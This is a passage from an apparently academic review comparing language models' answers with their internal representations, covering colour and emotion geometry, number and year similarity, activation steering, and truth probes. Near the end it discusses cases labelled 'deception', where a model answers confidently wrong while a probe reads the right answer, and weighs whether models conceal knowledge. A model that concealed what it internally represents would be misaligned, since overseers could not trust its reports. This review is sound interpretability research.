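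Scoring can also create a gap between a model's answers and its hidden states. Four small OpenELM models scored zero because none of their answers was in the required format, although their hidden states matched people 77% to 81% of the time. Most of the other models also scored close to zero when Linhardt and colleagues used the wording given to people, which didn't ask for a one-word reply.

The answers and activations of the largest Qwen model each matched people's judgements on 79% of the triplets. The two would always agree with each other if they erred on the same triplets, but would disagree on 42% of all triplets if they never erred on the same one. Their equal scores therefore don't show how often they agree.

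Models that reason before they answer can show the opposite gap. Linhardt and colleagues tested two small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The larger one's answers matched people's 80% of the time, but its hidden states matched them only 71% of the time. The researchers suggest that such a model can work out the relation between words over a long chain of reasoning, so its representations of the words don't have to be as easy to read. The base models had also specialised in mathematics, which could have had the same effect. But if the suggestion is right, a map based on the words alone will miss much of the computation behind a reasoning model's answer.

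### Geometry that fades before the output

The best layer in these comparisons was often not the last. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) traced the geometry of colours, musical pitches, tastes and emotions through every layer of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a short phrase containing, for instance, a colour's hexadecimal code and recorded the hidden state at the last token. For each layer, they used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to draw a two-dimensional map, which they compared with a map from human data.

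In the early layers, the colours had little recognisable arrangement. Further on they formed a circle like the human colour wheel, which broke up in the later layers. Pitches formed an arc in the middle layers that later became distorted. Tastes matched the human map only briefly, in the early layers. The arrangement of emotions also took shape partway through, but survived much better in the later layers.

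*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) found a similar decline for colours that people had described in words, such as "dark green". It compared the similarities between colours in the hidden states with those in a standard colour space, where distances approximate the differences people see. The score is 1 if the two patterns match and close to 0 if they are unrelated. These are the average scores for samples of 122 English descriptions.

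| Model | Highest score | Layer | Score at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.25 | about 4 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |

The two studies agree about the fall but not about the rise. In three of these models, the colour geometry was best at layer 0, which holds the vectors that tokens start with, before the model has processed anything. The difference may come from the prompts. A model has to work out that the code #9B081A means a dark red, which could take several layers, whereas "dark green" already contains a colour word. Loyola and colleagues found that descriptions with a basic colour word scored three to four times higher at their peak than those without one. They also averaged over all the tokens of a description instead of using only the last.

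Even the highest scores are low, but raw distances reflect much besides colour. Probes trained to distinguish warm colours from cool ones reached accuracies as high as 96.7%, again in the early layers.

A similar rise and fall occurs outside perception. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) measured how clearly hidden states group abstract reasoning problems by their underlying pattern. The grouping was clearest, on average, 47.5% of the way through the network, and models that grouped the problems more clearly also solved more of them (correlation 0.71).

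The models may still be able to use the colour wheel even if their last layers don't preserve it, because later tokens can draw on a phrase's vectors at every layer, including those where the wheel is intact. At the end of a phrase, the last layers mainly have to predict the next word, and the wheel may be of little use for that. As Singh and Chopra note, Marjieh and colleagues had already recovered the colour wheel from models' answers. A disagreement between such answers and a last-layer map could therefore be a measurement error caused by reading the wrong layer. Nobody has shown this for colour, because neither study asked its models how similar the colours were.

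### A comparison that changes two things at once

Comparing one model's answers with another model's last layer raises a further problem. Thomas studied 600 statements in *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs*, a small student project at the University of Newcastle in Australia. A third were quotations from well-known writers, a third were mundane remarks, and a third were pseudo-profound statements, which sound deep but have no clear meaning ("You are constantly transcending into understanding").

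Thomas took hidden states for all the statements from the last layer of the base version of Llama 3 8B. The chat version, which has had instruction tuning and training on human feedback, rated the similarity of 180 of the statements in pairs, from 0 to 100. Multidimensional scaling turned each set of distances into a three-dimensional map. On the base model's map, mundane statements were largely separate, while profound and pseudo-profound ones partly overlapped. The map from the chat model's ratings was similar, but the groups overlapped more. Thomas suggests that training on human feedback may have weakened the distinction between profound and pseudo-profound statements.

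The comparison can't show this, because it changes both the model and the kind of evidence. The extra overlap could come from the tuning, or from the difference between ratings and activations. It could even come from the scaling, since three dimensions fitted the ratings less well (a stress of 0.24, compared with 0.20). Thomas also compared the maps by eye rather than correlating them. Recording the chat model's hidden states for the same 180 statements would have separated the first two possibilities.

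Some evidence suggests that tuning isn't the main cause. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of models from six families. In five of them, including Llama 3.1 8B, the two versions' maps of 21 emotions correlated at 0.92 or more. The exception was the smallest model, a one-billion-parameter Gemma, whose base version's hidden states almost all pointed in the same direction. But emotions may not be typical. Linhardt and colleagues found that the Qwen models' hidden states matched people's judgements much better after tuning, though they had also placed the words inside a chat prompt for the tuned versions only.

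The wording of the request is another plausible reason for the overlap. Thomas asked how similar the statements were rather than how profound they were. A linear classifier trained on the base model's full hidden states sorted the statements into the right category 98% of the time, so the hidden states contained information that separates the categories. Even so, the main axis of the map reflected how concrete the words were. A chat model judging overall similarity might also attend mainly to concreteness and subject matter. The classifier may have learned to recognise three styles rather than profundity, since the quotations came from famous authors, the pseudo-profound statements from a program that filled in templates, and the mundane ones from Claude. The project's results are compatible with any of the four explanations and give no particular reason to suspect dishonesty.

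### Similar emotion maps, opposite behaviour

Jeong also found that models with very different behaviour can have similar internal maps. Jeong based the maps on hidden states from short passages describing someone who felt each of the 21 emotions. Correlations between the tuned models' maps ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, excluding the small Gemma model. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B were a typical pair, at 0.81.

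The two models behaved very differently. When a user insisted on a wrong answer for five turns, the Qwen model abandoned its correct answer in eight of ten scenarios, and the Llama model did so in two. The Llama model was also better at following instructions about format, such as writing exactly three sentences (0.85 against 0.61 for Qwen). Jeong concludes that such differences arise in a later stage of processing that draws on the shared representation of emotions.

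The behaviour here, a model's willingness to back down over a fact, has nothing to do with emotions, and there was little reason to expect it to affect how close the model puts "gloomy" to "sad". The result therefore doesn't show behaviour and representation disagreeing. Jeong didn't ask either model to judge how alike the emotions were, so the result doesn't support any of the four explanations. It does suggest a useful experiment, which is to ask two models with nearly the same internal map to rate how similar the emotions are. If their ratings were quite different, the ratings would have to depend on something the map leaves out, such as how each model uses a rating scale.

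Jeong's checks on method matter more for comparing answers with activations. In an alternative procedure, a model writes stories about an emotion and the researcher records its hidden states partway through. The map from stories correlated with the map from reading passages at only 0.09 for the same Mistral model and 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B. Changing eight settings of the story procedure at once, such as the prompts and the layer, produced maps that correlated at 0.02 and 0.03 with the earlier ones. Even storing the model's numbers less precisely lowered the correlation to 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, perhaps because a tiny rounding difference can change one word of a story and then everything after it.

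Two maps of one model's emotions, made by different methods, can therefore differ far more than maps of two different models made by the same method. Before attributing a mismatch between a model's emotion ratings and its activations to the model itself, researchers would need to check that different maps of its activations agree with one another.

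## Numbers, years and quantities: paired measurements and tests that alter activations

Numbers have a known order, so a model's answers about them can be right or wrong, like its answers about cities. Researchers have also altered a model's hidden states partway through a comparison of numbers and checked whether its answer changed, a test they have rarely tried with cities.

### Rating every pair of numbers

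Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tried to predict the ratings from two measures of distance.

Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. It does not depend on the size of the numbers, so 785 is closer to 685, which takes one replacement, than to 791, which takes two.

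The other distance depends on their ratio. Someone who can just tell a 100-gram weight from a 110-gram one can usually just tell 1,000 grams from 1,100. Psychologists call this Weber's law: the smallest difference people notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity. A logarithmic scale has the same property, since it puts 1, 10 and 100 at equal intervals. Marjieh and colleagues used the formula

$$d(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|}$$

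with a tiny constant added to each number so that it works for zero. For positive numbers, this is 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The log distance between 10 and 20 is 0.5, but between 500 and 510 it is only 0.02.

On average across the six models, the two distances together explained 72.6% of the variance in the ratings. The researchers also repeated the questions with each number written inside "int( )" or "str( )", which programmers use to mark a value as a whole number or as text.

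| How the question gave the numbers | Log distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| As whole numbers | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| As text | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The labels moved the ratings in the expected direction, but neither label removed the influence of the other distance. Random variation probably explains little of this. When the researchers asked the plain question again with some randomness in the sampling, the correlation between each model's new and old ratings was between 0.79 and 0.96.

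For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, they also trained two probes on hidden states: an "integer" probe to predict the log distance between the two numbers in the question, and a "string" probe to predict their edit distance. The integer probe's output correlated at 0.917 with log distance and 0.393 with edit distance. The string probe's output correlated at 0.650 with edit distance and 0.527 with log distance.

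Log distance and edit distance have a correlation of 0.266, so even a probe that picked up only log distance would correlate a little with edit distance. If the integer probe's errors were random, its correlation with edit distance would be about 0.24 (0.917 × 0.266). The actual figure is clearly higher, and the gap is much larger for the string probe (0.527 against an expected 0.17). The linear probes evidently could not separate the two kinds of information completely.

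The model's judgements and internal geometry, which appear to match here, are not independent. The researchers trained the probes on the theoretical distances, which biases the probes' maps towards those distances, just as training on true coordinates does. They also read the hidden states at the colon after "Rating", the last token before the answer. By then the model has nearly finished working out a rating that mixes both distances, and a probe could recover some of each from that rating alone. Hidden states recorded at the numbers would be a better place to look for a separate internal map.

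### Choosing a test tube

There is no correct answer to how similar 100 and 200 are, so a rating influenced by their digits isn't a mistake. Marjieh and colleagues therefore set a problem that has a correct answer. The model must choose which of two test tubes, containing a compound at 685 and 791 parts per million, is closer to a target of about 785. The correct choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target.

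Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 36.86% of three-digit cases and 47.03% of five-digit ones. GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.41%. Llama 3.1 70B was in between, at 11.38% and 19.04%.

The ratings would have predicted these errors poorly. Log distance alone explained 0.78 of the variance in the 70-billion-parameter Llama's ratings but only 0.43 in GPT-4o's, while edit distance alone explained 0.11 for Llama and 0.36 for GPT-4o. These figures suggest that GPT-4o would confuse the test tubes more often than Llama, but it hardly ever did. GPT-4o probably took "similar" to include how the numbers look, and ignored their appearance when the question was about a concentration, so the string-like part of its judged map mostly reflects how it interpreted the question.

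### Years and the present

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models the same kind of question about every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They suspected that models judge years by their distance from the present, much as 2005 and 2015 may seem further apart to us than 1615 and 1625. Their formula for two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of a reference year $R$ is

$$d(i,j) = \big|\log|R-i| - \log|R-j|\big|$$

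If the years are on opposite sides of $R$, the formula adds the two logarithms. With $R$ at 2025, the distance from 2005 to 2015 is 0.69 and the distance from 1615 to 1625 is about 0.02, although both pairs are ten years apart. The formula is unreliable very close to $R$, since it is undefined at 2025 and gives a distance of zero between 2024 and 2026.

Li and colleagues set $R$ to 2025 by hand instead of fitting it to each model's ratings. Those ratings also depend on the digits, the size of the number and what happened in each year, and they argued that a fitted year would absorb these influences and mean little. As a separate check, they looked for the stretch of years in which each model rated neighbouring years as least similar. Five models had a fairly clear one, at 2010, 2011, 2012, 2020 and 2024. These years are all fairly recent but earlier than 2025, and the researchers caution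 that other influences affect them too.

They also asked about the same four-digit figures but called them "numbers" instead of "years". These are the shares of variance that each distance explained for two of the larger models.

| Model and wording | Log distance | Edit distance | Distance relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, "year" | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, "number" | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
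| GPT-4o, "year" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, "number" | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The Llama results support the idea of a reference year, since the new formula does best for years and ordinary log distance does best for numbers. GPT-4o's results don't support it, because the formula fits its ratings of numbers even better than its ratings of years, though numbers have no reference year. GPT-4o may have recognised the numbers as likely years, or the formula may fit for some other reason, such as the change in every digit between 1999 and 2000. The formula did best in six of the 12 models, but in one of those six it explained less than 4% of the variance. For two other models, none of the distances explained any of the variance.

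The internal evidence has the same weakness as the probes for numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the theoretical distances from hidden states at the last token of the question. In the Qwen models, log distance was easiest to read in the early layers and distance relative to 2025 in later ones. The model may gradually build a representation of the present, or later layers may just be closer to the answer. The researchers did not alter any activations to test these explanations.

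They did find a possible source for the pattern. Three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts, bunched together years in the distant past and future. People write less about the year 2400 than about 2010, so the training data has less to distinguish 2400 from 2401.

### Weber's law in the hidden states

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used a more direct method, measuring distances between the hidden states for different quantities. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and reported failed predictions as well as successful ones.

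The two main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli gave each model short sentences containing one of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, one of 19 durations from a second to a year, or one of 14 lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Cacioli then compared the resulting distance matrices with one based on differences in value and one based on differences in logarithm.

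Logarithmic spacing fitted better for both models and all three kinds of quantity at all 16 layers in the second half of each network, which Cacioli had chosen in advance as primary. For numbers in the Llama model, the hidden states correlated with logarithmic spacing at 0.93 to 0.96 and with even spacing at 0.51 to 0.69. One possible cause is that small numbers are much more common in text. In six million mentions of whole numbers, frequency fell steadily as the numbers grew, in roughly the pattern that theories of efficient coding in the brain associate with a logarithmic scale. But Cacioli did not train models on text with different number frequencies, so this remains a correlation.

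Earlier research had seemed to find a different shape. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reported that linear probes could read a number's value at every layer. Cacioli argues that both results can be right, because a smooth curve is close enough to a straight line for a linear probe to work. "Logarithmic" is a loose description, because rank correlations can't distinguish a logarithm from other curves that compress large values, and for durations a different curve often fitted slightly better.

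Size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances between numbers, and the number of digits accounted for 8% to 15%. But the number of digits is a cruder measure of resemblance than edit distance, so these results don't rule out the mixture that Marjieh and colleagues found.

### Good geometry, mixed answers

Cacioli then tested whether the models' answers also followed Weber's law. In the main task, the models chose the larger of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". If a model relies on a logarithmic scale, its accuracy should depend on the ratio between the quantities.

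Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio between the quantities, rising from 75.2% when the larger was 5% bigger to 89.2% when it was three times as big. Cacioli estimated that Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart reliably, which is within the human range of 10% to 25%, although the confidence interval ran from 4% to 36%. But its accuracy rose much less steeply than a person's would. A person with a 20% threshold would be close to guessing at a 5% difference and almost always right when one quantity was three times the other. Accuracy also depended on the ratio in a Qwen model that Cacioli added later.

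Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, but its accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio. It also scored exactly 50% when choosing the larger of two numbers written in digits, apparently because it favoured one answer position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the same internal geometry as Llama but lacks a working readout for comparisons.

In a later experiment in the same study, Cacioli gave both models different comparisons between numbers in digits, and both answered more than 97% correctly. Mistral can evidently compare numbers when the question is suitable, so its 50% score is better evidence of a badly chosen question than of a missing readout.

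The hidden states of Llama's base version fitted logarithmic spacing as well as the tuned version's (0.95 against 0.94), but the base version scored 50% on the main task. Cacioli infers that the model acquires this geometry in pretraining and learns to use it during instruction tuning. However, a base model may do badly simply because it doesn't follow instructions. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested five other base models on which of two quantities was larger. The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart.

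### Durations, lengths and the missing check

In Cacioli's study, the gap between the models' hidden states and their answers was largest for durations and lengths. The hidden states again fitted logarithmic spacing, but both models scored between 47% and 50% when asked which of two durations or lengths was greater, no better than guessing.

These questions mixed units, so a model might have had to compare 200 days with a year, and its failure could come from trouble converting units. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with every duration in seconds and every length in metres if the hidden states for equal quantities in different units were too dissimilar. They were too dissimilar, with "120 seconds" further from "2 minutes" than from other durations in seconds. But Cacioli didn't run the single-unit test, reasoning that both models were at chance anyway and the overall verdict on Weber's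 law would not change. That test could have shown whether the models fail at comparing durations or only at converting them.

The mixed units may also have improved the apparent geometry. Durations given in seconds are usually shorter than those given in days, so a model that only grouped expressions by unit, and placed "minutes" between "seconds" and "hours", could produce a fairly good logarithmic map without representing how long any particular duration was.

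Sasaki and colleagues' results suggest that models might compare the numbers and the units separately instead of converting them. They asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the lengths were very different, but often failed when they were close. For lengths within about 60% of each other, the true difference explained 2% of the variation in how strongly one of the models, Qwen3 4B, preferred one answer over the other. A rule based only on which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76%.

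With 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers and the units point to different answers, since 110 is more than 1.2 but a metre is longer than a centimetre. A model may then answer wrongly because it weighs these two cues badly, even if it has no false belief about either length. If Cacioli's lengths were as close together as the pairs of numbers were, many of those questions would have been difficult in this way.

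Embedding models have even more trouble. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 of them on lengths, masses, volumes and times. In both of the models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two contain a decimal. Training a linear probe to reweight the vectors raised the average rank correlation with the true distances only from 0.33 to 0.36. These models are not built to answer questions, but the results show that internal representations can be less accurate than judgements when the two disagree.

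### Probes that know which number is larger

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a clearer gap between models' judgements and their internal representations. They asked models to compare numbers in two notations, typically with questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. They trained a probe to predict the right answer from the hidden state at the end of the question.

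| Model | Probe (% correct) | Model's answers (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 |

GPT-4.1, whose hidden states are not public, answered 94.2% correctly, so the difficulty mostly affected the smaller models. All the models compared numbers reliably when both were in the same notation.

Dishonesty is again an unlikely explanation, because no model scored below chance. Llama 2 and Mistral gave the second number almost every time, whatever the values were.

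It's harder to tell whether the models had compared the numbers themselves. A probe can subtract one quantity from another, so if the hidden state contained the sizes of both numbers, the probe could have worked out which was larger. Yuchi and colleagues tested this by training other probes to estimate each number's size and then comparing the estimates. In four of the seven models they probed, the direct probe did much better than this method when the numbers were close, which suggests that those models had compared the numbers before answering.

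Further training on such questions raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. When the researchers also rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read the comparison, accuracy reached 95%. The hidden states and the answers seem connected, but this procedure trained both at once.

### Changing a hidden state

To find out what a model uses, researchers can change a hidden state and let the model finish its computation. The simplest method is to add a vector. If $h$ is the hidden state, $v$ is a direction associated with larger numbers and $\alpha$ sets the strength, the new state is

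$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the model uses this direction as a measure of size, raising one number's value along it should make the model more likely to call that number the larger. A big enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers also need to add random vectors of the same length. The test supports a conclusion about size only if the chosen direction has a larger effect than the random ones.

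Cacioli found a direction for size by training a probe on the 26 numbers, then added that direction to the hidden states during 200 comparisons. The planned experiment used numbers written in digits and failed because the models were already almost always right. An exploratory version used the harder questions in mixed formats. The table gives the average change in the models' answers as a multiple of the change from random directions.

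| Model | Earlier layer | Layer where the geometry was clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.07 (layer 5) | 1.22 (layer 23) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.85 (layer 13) | 2.29 (layer 22) |

In Llama, the layer whose geometry best matched the true values of the numbers had hardly any special influence on the answer. Layer 5 matched them less well but did have such an influence, although the answers changed by only about 2.8 percentage points on average. Someone who chose a layer by its geometry would therefore have picked one that seems to matter little for the comparison. The contrast between layers is much weaker in Mistral.

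The direction is also uncertain. The probe had 4,096 weights but was trained on only 26 numbers, so countless directions could fit them perfectly. Cacioli checked that the main axis of variation among the numbers was related to size, but didn't test other directions that fitted equally well.

### What such changes can prove

If adding a direction changes the answer in the expected way, and random directions don't, then that direction is sufficient to influence the answer. To test whether the model needs it, researchers can remove it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this for a direction that separates one language from another, using the formula

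$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state and $v$ has length 1. This sets the state's position along $v$ to the average and leaves everything else unchanged.

Neither test is decisive. Removing a direction may have no effect because another part of the network contains the same information. Adding one may have no effect because the researchers chose the wrong direction, or because the model had already used the information at an earlier layer. This last possibility could explain the result at Llama's layer 23. If the model has finished comparing the numbers by then, changing how it represents a number's size would be too late to affect the comparison, even if the number's hidden state still contains a good map.

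An effect can also mislead, because a large change to the activations may produce a hidden state that never occurs in normal use. The model's response to that state may reveal little about how it usually works. Researchers can reduce this risk by copying in part of a hidden state from a run on a different question, so that the model itself has produced each part.

A successful test shows that a representation can affect one kind of answer, but it may not affect other kinds. Philosophers disagree about how much use, and what kind, would make a representation a belief.

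### Following a comparison through a model

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used copying to trace how Qwen 2.5 7B finds the larger of two numbers. They gave it prompts such as "The maximum of 12 and 4 is" and recorded its hidden states for 2,000 ordered pairs.

The numbers lay along a curve in the hidden states at layer 13, but one straight direction was enough to control the comparison. At layer 14, part of the attention mechanism copied the first number's value to the position of the second, where the two values occupied a plane in a 3,584-dimensional space. A dozen neurons in layers 14 and 15 then computed which was larger. When the researchers held these neurons fixed, changes to the plane had much less effect on the answer.

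In one example, the question is about 3 and 10, and the correct answer is 10. When the researchers copied in activations from a question about 60 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activations carried the information that the first number was larger, but not that it was 60, so later layers produced the first number in the model's own question.

The comparison finished about halfway through the network's 28 layers. If Llama works similarly, that would support the idea that Cacioli's intervention at layer 23 came too late. The comparison also depends on only one direction in the hidden states, which illustrates why raw distances may match a model's answers poorly. Hindupur and colleagues stress that they have shown only that this direction is sufficient, since the model might be able to find the larger number without it.

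Other tasks seem to rely on different representations. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that altering circular representations of individual digits affected arithmetic more than altering a representation of the number's overall size. According to its limitations section, a model may hold several representations of the same number at once. If so, there may be no single representation that contains the model's belief about the number.

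### Straight lines and curves

The way researchers measure distance between hidden states can also create a disagreement. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They made one map from the hidden states and another from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, and drew a smooth curve through the items on each map.

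| Items | Correlation using distances along the curve | Correlation using straight lines between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Using straight lines for the age data would have shown a large mismatch between hidden states and behaviour. The correlations are higher with curves partly because both curves run through the ages in the same order. The hidden states also came from layer 28 of 32, close to the output, so they would tend to match the model's answer.

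The researchers therefore moved the hidden states and checked how the model's answers changed. When they moved a state along the curve from Monday towards Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days. So the curve is more than a product of the method used to draw it. Hindupur and colleagues' comparison needed only a straight direction, so the right way to measure distance may depend on the task.

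There is some evidence of the same kind for dates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) moved hidden states along a curve for time and had some success in changing the year a model gave for songs, films and books. This extends Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with a single neuron.

A successful intervention does not always show that the model already had the right answer. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) studied models that miscount objects in pictures. Pushing the models' hidden states along a direction found by a probe improved the counts, while random directions made them worse. But the researchers chose that direction by subtracting the direction for the model's wrong count from the direction for the true count. They needed the right answer to do this, so part of the improvement may have come from information they supplied.

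### Two current years in one model

Li and colleagues assumed that a model measures other years from a single present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption. They asked models directly what year it was. They also had the models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and found the first year for which each model preferred "is" or "will" to "was".

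After instruction tuning, the two methods gave years within one year of the end of the training data. Taken alone, this result suggests that both answers come from one belief about the date.

In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, researchers found a single direction that controlled the choice of tense from layer 4 to layer 22. Replacing the value along this direction with its value for another year usually changed the verb to match. When they asked the model directly for the year, they found no part of the network that controlled the answer in a comparable way.

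Telling models that it was a different year changed their direct answer in 94.6% of cases but the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. This is weak evidence by itself, since a model can repeat a year from its instructions without changing anything else. Editing the models' weights is a better test. Edits aimed at the verbs moved the implied year to within six years of the target but hardly affected the year the models gave when asked.

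Before the edit, the year the model gave as the date matched the year implied by its choice of verb. After the edit, it could treat 2030 as the past when choosing a verb and still answer "2023" when asked for the date. Agreement between two measurements therefore doesn't prove that they have a common source. Neither response would have to be a lie, and asking the question more clearly would not make them agree.

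## True and false statements: when a probe and an answer disagree

Much of the debate about whether language models encode information that their answers don't reflect concerns statements such as "Madrid is in Spain", which a model can classify as true or false. Researchers look for a single direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones, then compare each statement's position along that direction with the model's answer.

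### One axis instead of a map

A single axis from true to false reveals much less about a model's errors than a map does. On a map, a mistake about one city distorts its distances to all the others, and the pattern of errors can reveal the cause. Fifty statements give only fifty verdicts, and almost any combination of them is possible, so if a model wrongly calls one statement true, its other verdicts usually don't show why.

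Logic provides a few useful checks on truth probes. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and "A and B" is true only if both parts are. Some probes fail these checks.

### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements they have already labelled true or false. They record the hidden state at the end of each statement, usually at the full stop, and subtract the average over all the statements. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probe's probability that a statement is true is

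$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (h - \mu)}}$$

Here $h$ is the statement's hidden state, $\mu$ is the average, and $w$ is a list of weights. Training adjusts $w$ until the true statements get probabilities near 1 and the false ones get probabilities near 0. The resulting $w$ is the "truth direction".

The usual score for the model's answer needs no training. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ask the model whether a statement is true or false, and compare the probabilities it gives to the two words:

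$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"true"})}{p(\text{"true"}) + p(\text{"false"})}$$

Researchers often evaluate both scores by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that answers "true" to every statement can still have a high AUC if it generally gives the true ones higher scores.

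*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) was one of two studies that year that did much to make truth directions prominent. It found that true and false statements separated clearly in the hidden states of the two larger Llama-2 models. Probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Adding the truth direction to the hidden states for a false statement made the models much more likely to call it true. But the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the direction could represent whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true.

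Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. A probe's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones was 40 percentage points higher than a LLaMA model's accuracy at answering the questions. But the tasks were different, because the probe only had to judge supplied answers, where guessing would be right half the time, while the model had to write its own. Shifting the activations in a truthful direction also raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

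### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu and colleagues examined such disagreements question by question in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual assertions (CREAK). For each question, they recorded the probability that the model and the probe each gave to the correct answer. The model and the probe could each be confidently right, uncertain or confidently wrong, which makes nine combinations.

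A probe and an answer can disagree in three ways. In confabulation, the answer is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain. In "deception", the answer is confidently wrong but the probe is confidently right. The third kind, heterogeneity, shows up only across many questions.

| Questions (% correct) | GPT2-XL's answers | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J's answers | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
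| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes were always more accurate, but much of their advantage came from uncertain questions. A probe that only slightly favours the right answer is still counted as correct, so it can be more accurate overall without often confidently contradicting the model. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. The GPT-J probes were well calibrated: when they gave a probability of 70%, they were right about 70% of the time. The model's own probabilities were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two sets.

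Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also produced many in which the probe was wrong. The models' answers on CREAK were hardly better than guesses. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and thought a better one would probably change the CREAK results substantially. These cases are therefore weak evidence that either model was concealing anything.

Liu and colleagues found that a weighted average of the probe's and the answer's probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six cases. For GPT-J on SciQ, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. The answers evidently contained some correct information that the linear probe missed. We would not expect this if the probe read what the model really believed and the answers were a corrupted version of it.

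The probe was also trained on labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK. The probe was still more accurate on BoolQ, by 1.7 points.

### An answer on the wrong side of a threshold

A misplaced threshold can make a model appear to hide almost everything it knows. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions did, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right 50% of the time. A probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.96, even on forms of argument the probe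 had not been trained on.

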